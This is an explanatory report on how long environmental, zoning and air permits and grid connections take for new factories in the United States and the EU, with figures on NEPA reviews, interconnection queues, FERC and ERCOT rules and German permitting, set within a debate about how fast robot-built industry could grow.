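Someone who expects approvals to hold builders back could accept Binder's equation and put in a longer lag. If most factories get their permits within a few months, the doubling time stays close to a year. But growth could be two or three times slower if the typical wait is several years and comes after the builder has paid for the machines.

A three-year wait for a grid connection might shrink as robots make more transformers and lines. It might stay the same length if most of the time goes to reviews and approvals rather than to making and installing equipment.

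Both cases also depend on how much a builder can overlap the waits by applying early and seeking the permits and the power connection at the same time.

All of this assumes that the builder asks for permission. A builder who doesn't ask has no approvals to wait for, and can keep building unless someone notices the factories and stops them.

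## How long environmental, zoning and building approvals take in the United States

Approvals in the United States can take a few weeks or several years, depending mainly on the site and on what the plant emits. A plant with low emissions, on industrial land without wetlands, may need only site plan approval, a building permit and a state permit for a minor source of air pollution. The imaginary plant with furnaces could also need a rezoning and a major air permit, and a wetland on the site could trigger federal environmental review.

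The best statistics on waiting times cover that federal review, which many private factories never go through. There is much less evidence on the approvals that most factories need.

### How long federal review takes

Federal agencies take more than 100,000 actions a year that fall under NEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). These actions include granting permits, funding projects and allowing companies to cross federal land. Historically, agencies have handled at least 95% of them through categorical exclusions, about 4% through environmental assessments and 1% or less through environmental impact statements.

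Probably well below 1% of federal actions need a full environmental impact statement. *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA, covers 1,903 final statements over 15 years. That is about 127 a year, or one for every 800 or so federal actions, although the count excludes supplements and statements that one agency adopted from another.

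Environmental impact statements that agencies finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years. The Council on Environmental Quality measured this from the notice of intent, in which an agency announces that it will prepare a statement, to the final version.

| Year of final statement | Median time | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
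| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

Some environmental impact statements take far longer than the median. Of the 1,903 statements from 2010 to 2024, agencies finished 542 within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

The whole process usually takes longer than the published median, which covers only the time from the notice of intent to the final statement. Before the notice, the builder spends months surveying the site, designing the plant and preparing an application. After the final statement, the agency still has to decide whether to approve the project, which typically took another 2.8 months, and opponents can then sue. The Council also excluded statements that agencies cancelled or withdrew, so a builder who gave up after five years doesn't appear in the figures.

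The Council did not separate private factories from large infrastructure projects, land-management plans and new regulations, so its figures don't show whether a factory's review is likely to be shorter or longer than the median.

Environmental assessments are quicker, but the Council found no comprehensive government-wide data on them. It cites an average of 9.6 months for assessments that the Department of Transportation started and finished between 2021 and 2023. This sample over-represents short assessments, because it excludes any that took four years and includes those started in late 2023 only if they finished within weeks.

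### Federal subsidies and the chip plants

Federal funding can make a private factory subject to NEPA review. *House Committee Advances SPEED Act* (Morales, 2025) describes many chip plants that were due to receive federal funding but slowed or stalled because it was unclear whether the funding made them major federal actions under NEPA.

In October 2024, 26 months after creating the chip subsidies, Congress exempted many subsidised chip projects from NEPA review through the Building Chips in America Act. A project was exempt if work began by the end of 2024, if its federal support was a loan or loan guarantee, or if grants covered no more than 10% of its cost.

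Besiroglu expects governments to waive rules when they have enough to gain, while Clancy thinks democratic policymaking is slow. The case of the chip plants supports both views. Congress wanted these factories enough to help pay for them, and it did exempt them, but the exemption took more than two years.

### Air permits

The Clean Air Act gives officials one year to grant or refuse a permit for a major source of pollution in an area that meets air-quality standards. The year starts only when the application is complete. Before then, the builder must model how the pollution would spread and justify its choice of controls. The law can also require up to a year of air measurements, though officials may accept a shorter period or existing data.

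The law firm Jenner & Block estimates that permitting often takes a year or more. This is the firm's impression, and it may overstate the typical time because clients are more likely to hire lawyers for difficult permits.

EPA has begun to let builders do more construction while they wait for a permit. In September 2025, it agreed with air-quality officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, that a company could put up the core and shell of a building before getting its permit. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Rule to Redefine “Begin Actual Construction”* (2026) explains that this first phase did not include polluting equipment, its foundations or its pollution controls.

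EPA's proposed rule of May 2026 would extend this approach to other sites. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposal Aims to Clarify Scope of Construction Activities* (2026), builders could lay foundations and put up walls and roofs before getting a permit if these had no pipes, wiring or anchor bolts designed specifically for polluting equipment. At the imaginary plant, most of the building could go up while officials considered the permit, but the furnace bases would have to wait.

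This could save a lot of time. In the invented case where both the air permit and the grid connection take 12 months, the plant opens in month 30. If the builder could do 8 of the 12 months of construction before the air permit arrived, the plant would open in month 22, even though officials would spend just as long on the permit.

Officials could still refuse the permit or require design changes, and the builder might have to tear out finished work. States with their own permit programmes may need to amend their regulations before the federal change applies there. EPA said in late 2025 that it intended to finish the rule in 2026.

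In areas that fail air-quality standards, a new major source of air pollution must offset its emissions with reductions elsewhere. EPA guidance issued in July 2026 would let officials grant the permit before the owner had secured particular reductions, National Law Review reports. The owner could then build the plant but could not run it until the reductions were secured. If suitable reductions were hard to find, the finished plant would stand idle, which slows growth more than the same wait before construction.

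Under an EPA rule that took effect on 26 October 2026, opponents of a factory generally cannot use its operating permit to reopen decisions that officials made in its construction permit, provided the public could comment on those decisions and challenge them in court. This better protects finished factories from late challenges, but it also gives opponents more reason to object at the start, when an objection can delay construction.

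### Wetlands and water

When builders can't avoid a wetland, the permit they need depends largely on how much of it they fill. A factory that fills no more than half an acre of federally protected wetland can often use a nationwide permit, which the US Army Corps of Engineers writes in advance for a category of development. The Corps normally has 45 days to respond to the builder's complete notice. Filling more than that half acre requires an individual permit, for which the Corps invites public comments and considers less damaging alternatives.

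The best-known figures on actual waits are more than twenty years old. The economists David Sunding and David Zilberman surveyed applicants and found that an individual permit took an average of 788 days and a nationwide permit 313 days. Justice Antonin Scalia quoted both figures in *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), a Supreme Court case about which wetlands the federal government can regulate. The survey did not focus on factories, and procedures have changed since. Still, it shows why a legal deadline is a poor guide to the whole wait, because completing an application can take much longer than the time allowed for a decision.

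The state must usually certify that a federally permitted project will meet water-quality requirements, and it has up to a year to decide. EPA (2026) announced a final rule on these certifications on 2 December. Owens (2026), in *EPA Narrows States' And Tribes' Water Permit Power*, reports that the rule narrows the ability of states and tribes to review and block projects. It removes some grounds for refusal, but this matters only for factories that need a federal permit.

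### State review, rezoning and building permits

Some states have their own environmental review laws. The California Environmental Quality Act affects many private factories that NEPA doesn't, because a discretionary decision by a city or county is enough to trigger it. For example, a county must consider the environmental effects before deciding whether to rezone land for a factory.

California law generally gives the local agency one year to finish a full environmental impact report after it accepts an application as complete. In June 2025, the state exempted advanced manufacturing plants from this review if they are on land zoned exclusively for industry, except in sensitive natural areas. A plant that made robot parts might qualify, but the exemption would be less useful to a builder who still needed the land rezoned.

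The time rezoning takes is hard to estimate because elected officials usually make the final decision. A planning commission typically holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, then the city council or county board votes, though it can postpone the vote or reject the request. An average approval time based on successful applications would leave out builders who withdrew when they realised they would lose.

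Some states limit how long local officials can take to decide on a permit. Washington State's default limit is 65 days for project permits that don't require public notice and 170 days for those that require a public hearing. These limits don't cover a rezoning that requires a change to the area's comprehensive plan. Days spent waiting for the applicant to supply missing information don't count toward the limit, so the total wait can be longer.

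Building permits are more predictable because officials check the drawings against written codes. Builders can also start construction before the review is finished. The International Building Code, a model code that most American jurisdictions use in some form, allows officials to approve the foundations before they have seen complete drawings for the rest of the building. The builder then proceeds without any guarantee that officials will approve the rest.

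The federal government's main statistics on building permits don't show how long factories wait for them. The Census Bureau's monthly survey covers new housing, and it counts permits issued but doesn't record when builders applied. The six months for zoning in the invented case is therefore only an illustration. A plant on a prepared industrial site might need no rezoning, while one that neighbours oppose might never get it.

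### Changes to federal review since 2023

In 2023, Congress set deadlines of one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an environmental impact statement. Agencies can extend these deadlines, and companies have trouble enforcing them before they pass. The Congressional Research Service describes the case of Signal Peak Energy, which wanted to expand a coal mine in Montana and sued in February 2024 to hold the government to the two-year limit. That August, a judge ruled the claim premature because the agency could still meet or extend the deadline. The agency finished its impact statement in June 2025.

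Under a 2025 federal law, a project sponsor who pays 125% of the expected cost of the environmental study gets a deadline of six months for an assessment or one year for a full statement. This weakens the premise that a builder can't speed up approvals, although it applies only to federal review and an agency might still miss the deadline.

The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations in April 2025. Federal agencies had all followed them since 1978, and each agency now sets its own procedures. Some have shortened theirs, but opponents can challenge the new procedures in court. A company whose factory needs decisions from two agencies may have to deal with two sets of rules.

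The Supreme Court made such lawsuits harder to win in May 2025. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil from Utah. The Court ruled that the reviewing agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells and distant refineries. It also told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study. Opponents of a factory would therefore find it harder to block its federal permit by arguing that the agency ignored the mines that would supply it.

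Congress then passed a much broader law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026), and the House by 249 to 176, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026, as the White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) reports. A narrower bill, the SPEED Act, had passed the House a year earlier but had not become law.

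The act cuts the deadline for filing many lawsuits from the usual six years to 150 days. Akin's *Senate Unveils Bipartisan Comprehensive Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) summarises the bill as introduced, which generally required plaintiffs to have taken part in the agency's process before they could sue. If a judge found a flaw in the review, the agency would usually have to correct it while the permit stayed in force.

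The bill was also meant to shorten the wait for other federal decisions after the review. Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026), which describes the text before the Senate's final amendment, reports a limit of 90 days for agencies that took part in the review and 120 days for the others. The amendment added a requirement to carry out reviews at the same time where possible. It also called for more disclosure of project permits and required agencies to publish permits for data centres.

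For factories, the act's definition of a major federal action may matter more than its deadlines. The bill as introduced left out private projects with little or no federal money or involvement, so a factory that needed only one minor federal permit might avoid NEPA review entirely. Agencies and judges will have to decide how much federal involvement triggers a review, which could slow early cases.

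Supporters of the act include labour unions, clean-energy companies and fossil-fuel companies. Many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Critics quoted in Scripps News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill aimed at lowering electricity costs* (2026) said it would weaken safeguards and make it harder for communities to challenge energy projects. Most Democrats in Congress voted against it, and some wanted to wait until 2027, when their party will control both chambers. The new majority may try to revise it.

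The act mainly changes federal environmental review, water permits, and the rules for endangered species and historic sites. House committees have considered separate bills on air permits. One would relax requirements for certain advanced manufacturing plants in areas with polluted air and let the president waive some of those requirements. City and county officials still decide whether a factory may be built on a particular site.

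### Whether review causes the delay

Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters the day before the signing that permitting was holding up more than a trillion dollars' worth of projects. He was promoting the act, and his total doesn't show how soon the projects would have gone ahead if they hadn't needed permits, because investors might still have been waiting for equipment or a grid connection.

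The Breakthrough Institute, a California think tank, reviewed appeals court decisions from 2013 to 2022. It found that NEPA lawsuits delayed energy projects by an average of 3.9 years, even though federal agencies won 71% of the cases, according to The Western Journal's *Green New Deal Lovers Beware*. Ten organisations brought almost half the cases, so a builder's risk of a long lawsuit may depend on whether one of a few groups opposes the project.

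But cases that reach an appeals court are unusual. Fewer than 1% of the federal actions that NEPA covers have ended in litigation. If 1% of actions each lost 3.9 years, the average delay across all actions would be about two weeks. A large, unpopular factory would be much more likely to face a lawsuit than a routine action, so its expected delay would be longer.

A lawsuit doesn't always stop construction. Judges seldom issue injunctions in these cases, so a builder with a valid permit may be able to continue. Until the new act, though, judges who found a violation ordinarily canceled the agency's decision. A lender might reasonably refuse to finance a factory that could lose its permit halfway through construction.

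A project with a long review may also be slow for reasons other than the review. The Council on Environmental Quality counted the time from start to finish, including pauses, which the agency, the applicant or Congress could have caused and which agencies did not consistently record. If an applicant ran out of money for a year, the review would appear to take a year longer. Large and controversial projects are also more likely to need a full environmental impact statement, and they would probably take longer than small ones even without it.

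After the final environmental impact statement, the regulations generally required agencies to wait at least 30 days before making a decision, but agencies took 5.3 months on average. The Council concluded that something other than its regulations was causing the extra delay. An agency might have had too few staff or an unresolved political dispute, problems that a shorter environmental study would not fix.

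The median fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.5 in 2021, before Congress set the statutory deadlines, which is some evidence that the longer waits were not inevitable. The Council published its figures in the last week of the Biden administration, which had an interest in showing progress, but the Council recalculated earlier years in the same way. The mix of projects may also have changed, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the improvement came from officials working faster.

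A slow review delays a factory's opening only if it is on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. For example, a builder might have to wait three years for power and need one year for construction, which can't start until the review ends. A two-year review that starts at the same time as the wait for power would cause no delay, but a three-year review would make the factory open a year late.

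## How long a grid connection takes in the United States

New power plants in the United States typically wait more than three years for an agreement to connect to the grid, and more than five before they start operating. Nobody publishes a comparable national figure for factories, which go through a different procedure. The wait for power plants still matters to factory builders, because a region that connects power plants slowly may have no spare electricity for a new factory.

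### What happens after a generator applies

The developer of a solar farm, battery or gas plant sends the grid operator a request that gives the project's size and location. Operators used to take requests in order of arrival. In July 2023 FERC approved Order 2023, which pushed them towards studying requests in groups called clusters. The order also brought in firmer deadlines, deposits, a requirement to prove that a project is ready, and penalties for withdrawing, according to S&P Global (2026).

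Engineers model the grid with the new plants running and look for lines and transformers that would overload. They then work out which upgrades would prevent the overloads and divide the cost among the developers. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues*, citing research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that connection costs have averaged $243 per kilowatt for solar farms and $218 for onshore wind. At the solar average, connecting a 200 MW farm would cost about $49 million. Costs were 44% higher for projects completed between 2019 and 2023 than for those completed in the previous five years.

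High costs make some developers withdraw, and each withdrawal changes the costs for the others. Suppose five plants share a $100 million upgrade and owe $20 million each. If two drop out, the other three owe about $33 million each. If one more drops out, the last two owe $50 million each. The smaller group might need a cheaper upgrade, or none. Engineers have to rerun the study to find out, and the remaining developers have to wait for the results.

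Large withdrawals are common. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that developers in one Southwest Power Pool cluster withdrew 126 projects, totaling 28.5 gigawatts (GW, or thousand megawatts), after seeing their first results.

A developer who accepts the cost signs an interconnection agreement, a contract with the owner or operator of the grid. The upgrades and the plant still have to be built. Advanced Energy United, a trade association, calls delays at this stage "persistent and opaque" in *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026). Its progress report, written by consultants, recommends that grid operators publish more about construction after the agreement, so data on this stage are weaker than data on the earlier ones.

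### How long generators wait

Berkeley Lab publishes the standard figures each year, and its 2026 edition covers grids with about 98% of the country's installed generating capacity. At the end of 2025, 1,312 GW of generation and 749 GW of storage were waiting for a connection, according to the American Public Power Association. About a quarter of the combined capacity already had a draft or signed agreement.

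The median time from a generator's connection request to a signed agreement was well over three years in 2025. The median time from request to operation was over five years in the regions that report it. The difference suggests that about two years pass between signing and operation, so most of the wait comes before the agreement. This is only a rough estimate because the two medians cover different projects.

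Most requests never become power plants. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they had asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, and 13% was running. More than 40% withdraw even after signing an agreement.

Developers also need land, permits, equipment, buyers for their power and lenders, and some apply before they have any of these, so the grid process alone may not explain why seven out of eight projects failed. The five-year median covers only plants that eventually opened. A developer who needs a particular plant at a particular site faces a long wait and a substantial risk that it will never open.

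### Whether the wait has started to fall

Power plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, according to Interconnection.fyi, a company that sells queue data. That is about eight months less than its figure of 5.5 years for 2025. Advanced Energy United put the 2025 median at five years, up from 20 months in 2005. Compared with that estimate, the 2026 figure is only about two months lower.

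FERC's reform can't explain much of that drop. A plant that opened in early 2026 after 4.8 years in the queue had joined it in 2021, about two years before FERC approved Order 2023. Six months is also a short period, so the median could have fallen just because more of the quicker projects happened to finish then.

Future median wait times may understate how long developers actually waited. In spring 2026, PJM removed 353 projects that had applied under its old rules and had not moved to the new process, so they had to reapply as new projects. If a developer applied in 2022 and again in 2026, measuring from the second request would leave out four years.

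There is better evidence of improvement in the early stages of the process. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months in 2025 and 40 months in 2024. When weak projects leave sooner, they cause fewer late restudies for other projects. Four large grid operators, including those in California and Texas, signed connection agreements for record amounts of capacity in 2025. California's queue is half the size it was in 2023.

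The queue has shrunk partly for other reasons. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) attributes the heavy withdrawals of late 2025 partly to changes in federal tax law. Developers are still applying. In the first half of 2026, they added 224 GW of requests and withdrew 245 GW.

Interconnection.fyi thinks FERC's reform is working, while Berkeley Lab thinks it is too early to tell. The queue is shorter and studies produce results sooner, but the lab seems right about the total wait, because the first large group of plants to go through the whole process under the new rules will probably open around the end of the decade.

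Grid operators are also hiring more staff and using automation and AI in their studies. This weakens the assumption that the offices that grant consent work at a fixed human speed. These changes help less with later stages, when developers must decide whether to pay and crews must build.

### What a factory has to wait for

After the utility studies a request for a large-load connection, the factory's owner agrees to pay for some or all of the new equipment, and the utility builds it.

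Utilities' estimates of this wait vary with the customer's size and location. A small workshop can often use the lines that already run past it. The imaginary 60 MW plant for robot parts would probably need its own substation. If the regional lines were full, it would also have to wait for new ones, perhaps many miles away. If the plant were built on the site of a closed steel mill, most of the equipment might already be in place.

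Dominion Energy, the Virginia utility that serves the world's largest concentration of data centres, said in 2024 that new data centres above 100 MW might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. This is a poor guide to an ordinary factory's wait, because the warning was for very large customers in an unusually crowded area. But it does show that a large load can wait longer than the typical power plant.

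No national dataset covers large loads the way Berkeley Lab's covers generators, mainly because requests to connect large loads go to many local utilities under different state rules. Power plants mostly apply through federally regulated procedures with public queues. Utilities and regulators also disagree about which customers count as large loads. A developer looking for the fastest connection can ask several utilities about the same project, so adding up the requests would count it more than once. National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026) lists speculative and duplicate requests among the problems that led FERC to act.

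PJM has proposed a registry of loads of 50 MW or more, which could provide some of the missing records for its region. Until such records exist, the 36 months for a connection in the invented case can't be checked against a national median.

### What federal regulators decided in 2026

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. It described the problems it saw but did not write a national procedure. According to National Law Review's *FERC “Show Cause Orders” Seek to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026), FERC believes operators should be able to finish transmission studies for large loads in 60 to 90 days.

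In the orders, FERC also seeks to make large customers pay for upgrades, partly to discourage people from requesting power they may never use. It asked operators to offer more flexible service to customers who can limit how much they draw, and to improve the rules for loads that share a site with a power plant.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study transmission service for large loads, including studies of whether the grid needs new lines (Mondaq, *FERC Directs Midcontinent Independent System Operator To Revise Tariff*, 2026). States keep their own powers, so a factory owner may get a quick transmission study under federal rules and still wait for a state or local decision.

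PJM responded with the combined one-year review of loads and generators. It would replace three full studies with a screening stage and one full study, and PJM expects it to take half as long as the current process, according to The Vanguard USA. A year is four to six times as long as FERC's target for load studies, but the review would also cover new power plants.

The reform itself has been slow. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider new rules, and PJM filed its plan 13 months later. Even if PJM takes the first applications in November 2027 as planned and the study lasts a year, the first applicants will get their results in late 2028, about three years after the Secretary's request. The White House supported data centres throughout, so this fits Clancy's expectation that governments will be slow to update rules for AI even when they want to change them.

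### Texas and the governor's pause

FERC's six orders did not cover the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. Texas has its own rules, including a 2025 state law that requires customers with loads of 75 MW or more to disclose information and to cut their use when the grid is short of power.

In June 2026, Texas regulators approved a process for studying large loads in groups, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026). The first group is called Batch Zero. Most applicants had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Mondaq, 2026). For a 100 MW factory, that is $5 million.

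By early August, ERCOT had connection requests for about 474 GW, more than five times its record peak demand, and about 90% was for data centres. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection and said none could proceed until it was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists the audit's questions, which cover electricity, water, subsidies, effects on neighbours, and who owns and controls each project.

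The pause had three exemptions, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026):

- data centres already under construction with approval to connect
- data centres that generate their own power and don't need the grid
- data centres in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid

Abbott's order concerned data centres, but it also delayed some factories. ERCOT stopped classifying and studying the whole of Batch Zero, so industrial plants of 75 MW or more had to wait too. They also had to prove that they qualified for the batch, though they did not have to answer the questions about community impact. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* reports that ERCOT expected the verification to take several months. At 60 MW, the imaginary factory would have avoided the stoppage. A builder planning many copies would have a reason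 to keep each under 75 MW.

Because of the audit, ERCOT also had to finish checking whether projects were ready before its engineers studied the grid, instead of during the study as planned. The proof could include a lease or deed and permits, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). Such checks remove speculative projects, which helps everyone behind them. But a builder who needs permits before the grid study can start can't do both at once, so the whole project takes longer. ERCOT's preliminary count in September had 362 projects in the batch, asking for 191.8 GW, and 373 outside it, asking for more than 300 GW.

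On 21 September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits for data centres, but some construction permits still went through. The state environmental agency then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications for staff to review, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The automated system had made approvals faster, and officials removed it within weeks.

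The agency resumed its reviews in November, after ERCOT finished collecting information on community impacts. By then, Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to stop data centre approvals until legislators pass stricter rules. She takes office in January 2027. ERCOT planned to report its full findings on 10 December.

Binder argues that states which block profitable industries will lose them to their neighbours. Abbott had welcomed the AI industry but halted it when opposition grew in both parties. A builder could not have predicted the pause on environmental permits from the published procedures, but it lasted only about two months, so competition between states may still limit how long such delays last.

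By early November, 93% of 465 data centre projects in Texas had answered ERCOT's questions. The state keeps individual answers confidential, but officials now have ownership details for hundreds of large projects in one place. This partly addresses the concern that a builder's records would be scattered among many offices, although the survey covered data centres and cryptocurrency mines, not factories.

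### Waiting for studies and waiting for equipment

Almost all the time before an agreement is signed is process time. Better software could shorten each study, but the timing of a restudy also depends on when other applicants make their decisions. For large loads, the process could take as little as FERC's 60 to 90 days if the region has spare capacity and the utility is ready to act.

After the agreement, the utility needs transformers, circuit breakers and sometimes new lines. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average delivery time for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. If Binder is right that making one takes three months, roughly nine-tenths of that time is spent waiting behind other orders. High-voltage circuit breakers have also taken two years or more.

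This backlog counts as physical time because nobody is waiting for an official's decision. Only more transformer factories would shorten it, so robots that could install a transformer in a day would not help. A utility can avoid losing this time by ordering transformers before the study ends, but it risks buying the wrong size.

New gas power plants also have to wait for turbines. Large turbines ordered in 2025 were often due for delivery near the end of the decade. Gas projects in the grid connection queue grew from 247 GW to 305 GW in the first half of 2026, and each one that goes ahead adds to the demand for turbines. In a region short of electricity, a factory whose substation is ready may still have to wait for a power plant.

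Building a transmission line takes much less time than the process that comes before it. The developers of SunZia, a line of about 550 miles between New Mexico and Arizona, applied for federal permission in 2008 and began construction in 2023, planning to finish in about three years. Robots might have cut construction to about one year, but the 15 years before it would have remained.

Getting a grid connection therefore involves two delays that faster construction barely affects, the wait for decisions and the wait for scarce equipment. The wait for equipment should shrink as an industrial boom expands supply. The wait for decisions could grow if the boom brings more connection requests, unless grid operators speed up their studies or build spare capacity in advance.

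### Data centres as competitors for power

Data centres are the main reason large loads now wait so long. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres. They compete with factories for spare capacity, engineers and transformers.

The request totals exaggerate how much power factories are losing to data centres. ERCOT left more than 300 GW of requests out of Batch Zero, and many of the projects still in it may never be built. Factories also often need less power than these projects. The average request in Batch Zero is about 530 MW, nearly nine times the demand of the imaginary plant, so a utility without enough capacity for another data centre might still have enough for the factory.

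Data centres probably delay factories most where both need the same new substation or transmission line. Nobody knows how many factories have lost a site or changed their plans as a result, because utilities don't publish connection requests in a form that would show it. A builder of robot factories might also need large data centres to run its AI, and its factories and data centres would then compete for grid connections.

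A factory that generates all its own electricity avoids the utility's study and restudies and the wait for grid upgrades. Its owner still needs local approval for the power station, a pipeline connection if the station runs on gas, and an air permit if it burns any fuel, which is the permit at issue in the dispute over xAI's turbines in Memphis.

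## Approvals and grid connection in Europe

German officials must normally decide on a factory's main permit within seven months of receiving a complete application. In parts of the Netherlands where the grid is congested, a business that asks for a large power connection may not get one until the 2030s. National authorities and grid companies handle these requests, but European Union (EU) law determines much of what they must check, and the EU is rewriting that law to speed up approvals.

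### What EU law requires of a factory

Authorities in each member state issue factory permits under national laws, which must implement EU directives. Two of these directives matter most for industry.

Under the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, countries must assess every new integrated chemical works or primary steelworks. For many other projects, including foundries and car plants, they may decide case by case or set size thresholds. The imaginary plant for robot parts has casting furnaces, so officials would probably have to decide, normally within 90 days, whether it needed an assessment. If it did, the builder would write a report on the likely effects and the public would get at least 30 days to comment. Officials must then decide within a reasonable time, but the directive sets no number of days.

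In Europe, the duty to assess a project depends on the type of project and its likely effects, so unlike American federal review, it applies even to a private factory that needs no government money.

The Industrial Emissions Directive covers larger plants in polluting industries. An iron foundry needs a permit under it if it can produce more than 20 tonnes of castings a day. The permit sets pollution limits based on the best techniques available to that industry. As with American air permits, owners have a reason to stay just under the threshold. The directive forbids running such a plant without a permit, but lets each country decide whether construction must also wait for one.

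### Germany's emissions-control permit

In Germany, a large polluting plant needs a permit under the Federal Immission Control Act before it can operate and, generally, before construction can start. "Immission" means pollution, noise or vibration at the point where it reaches people and nature. Iron foundries that can process at least 20 tonnes of molten metal a day must go through the full permit procedure. Those that can process between 2 and 20 tonnes normally use a simplified procedure, which has no public stage and a three-month limit.

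The full procedure starts with a file in which the builder describes the equipment, emissions, noise, waste and accident risks, usually with reports from outside experts. The file also includes the building drawings. Officials normally have a month to check whether anything is missing. The seven-month limit starts only when the file is complete.

The permit office then announces the project and displays the documents to the public for one month. If the plant falls under the Industrial Emissions Directive, people can object until a month after the display ends, so this stage takes about two months. Meanwhile the office consults the municipality and the authorities for areas such as water, nature and fire safety. It may also hold a meeting where objectors can question the builder.

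Officials can extend the seven-month deadline once, by up to three months, if the case is difficult or the builder has caused a delay. They need the builder's consent to extend it again. If the plant meets the legal requirements, they must grant the permit, even if the neighbours dislike the plant or the builder already owns many others.

The permit also includes the building permit and most other approvals, but not permission to take water from a river or the ground. One office therefore sees most of the plans for a site, but a builder with factories in several German states would deal with several offices.

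Local politicians have more freedom in deciding how land is used. If a site has no suitable development plan, the municipal council has to adopt one, which requires a separate environmental report and public display. Nobody has a legal right to such a plan. The council can work on it while the permit office reviews the factory, but if the council rejects the plan, the factory may not be able to be built there.

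### Building before the decision

Under an exception called early start, officials can let a builder who requests it begin before the permit arrives, if they expect to approve the plant and the builder has a legitimate interest in starting. The builder must promise to pay for any damage and to restore the site if the permit is refused. Since 2024, officials no longer have to predict whether the permit will be granted if the project is on an existing industrial site. Tesla built much of its Grünheide factory, near Berlin, under such early approvals.

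Early starts in Germany can cover the furnaces and tests of whether they work, which is far more than EPA's proposal would allow in the United States.

Suppose the permit application is complete in month 0, officials allow an early start in month 3 and construction takes 12 months. If the permit arrives in month 10, the plant opens in month 15. A builder who waited for the permit would open in month 22. But if the permit arrives in month 24, the plant is finished in month 15 and stands idle for nine months, because an early start doesn't cover normal production. The builder still opens a year earlier than by waiting, but has already paid for the idle machines.

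### Why seven months can become two years

The best data on permits under the German law are for wind farms, which go through the same offices as factories. Fachagentur Windenergie an Land, an agency that studies onshore wind, found that approvals in the early 2020s took about two years on average from application to permit. That is more than twice the longest period the law allows without the builder's consent.

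Much of the gap can arise before the legal time limit starts, for example if officials ask for another noise study. Some studies also have to wait for the right season, however many robots the builder has. A consultant can't count breeding birds in November, for instance. Wind farms probably face more disputes about birds and landscape than a foundry on an industrial estate, so two years may be too high an estimate for a typical factory.

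The European Commission estimated in 2012 that an environmental impact assessment in the EU took just under a year on average. The figure is old, and the time varied widely between countries.

Campaigners and industry disagree about what causes the delays. *EU governments gut nature protection, and permits will be no faster*, by the European Environmental Bureau and three other groups, blames a lack of money, staff and coordination in public authorities. *Call for caution* (2026), a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, also says that the EU governments' draft reforms miss the main causes. These groups want to keep the nature laws, so they have a reason to blame the authorities. But they are probably right that officials who already miss a seven-month deadline won't meet a new one just because it is shorter.

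### The Net-Zero Industry Act

The EU's Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024 limits how long authorities can take to approve factories that make clean-energy equipment, such as solar panels, batteries, wind turbines and heat pumps. Authorities have 12 months to approve a factory that can make less than 1 GW of equipment a year, and 18 months for a larger one. If the government recognises the factory as a strategic project, the limits fall to 9 and 12 months.

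The permitting deadlines cover all permits, including building permits and any approval for the grid connection. But they start only when the application is complete, and they exclude the time the builder takes to write the environmental report. A permit to connect also does not create spare capacity on the lines, so a factory could receive every approval in nine months and still have no power.

The act began to apply in June 2024. If a builder had filed a complete application for a large factory on the first day, officials could have taken until the end of 2025 to decide and still met the limit. It is therefore too early to judge the act by how many factories opened sooner. A factory for robot parts wouldn't normally qualify unless it mainly made components for the clean-energy industries on the act's list.

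Some evidence suggests that strategic labels change how officials behave. The campaign groups say a similar label in the Critical Raw Materials Act has pushed authorities to rush decisions before resolving environmental and safety risks. The groups were criticising the label, but if they are right, it does speed up decisions.

### Proposals that are not yet law

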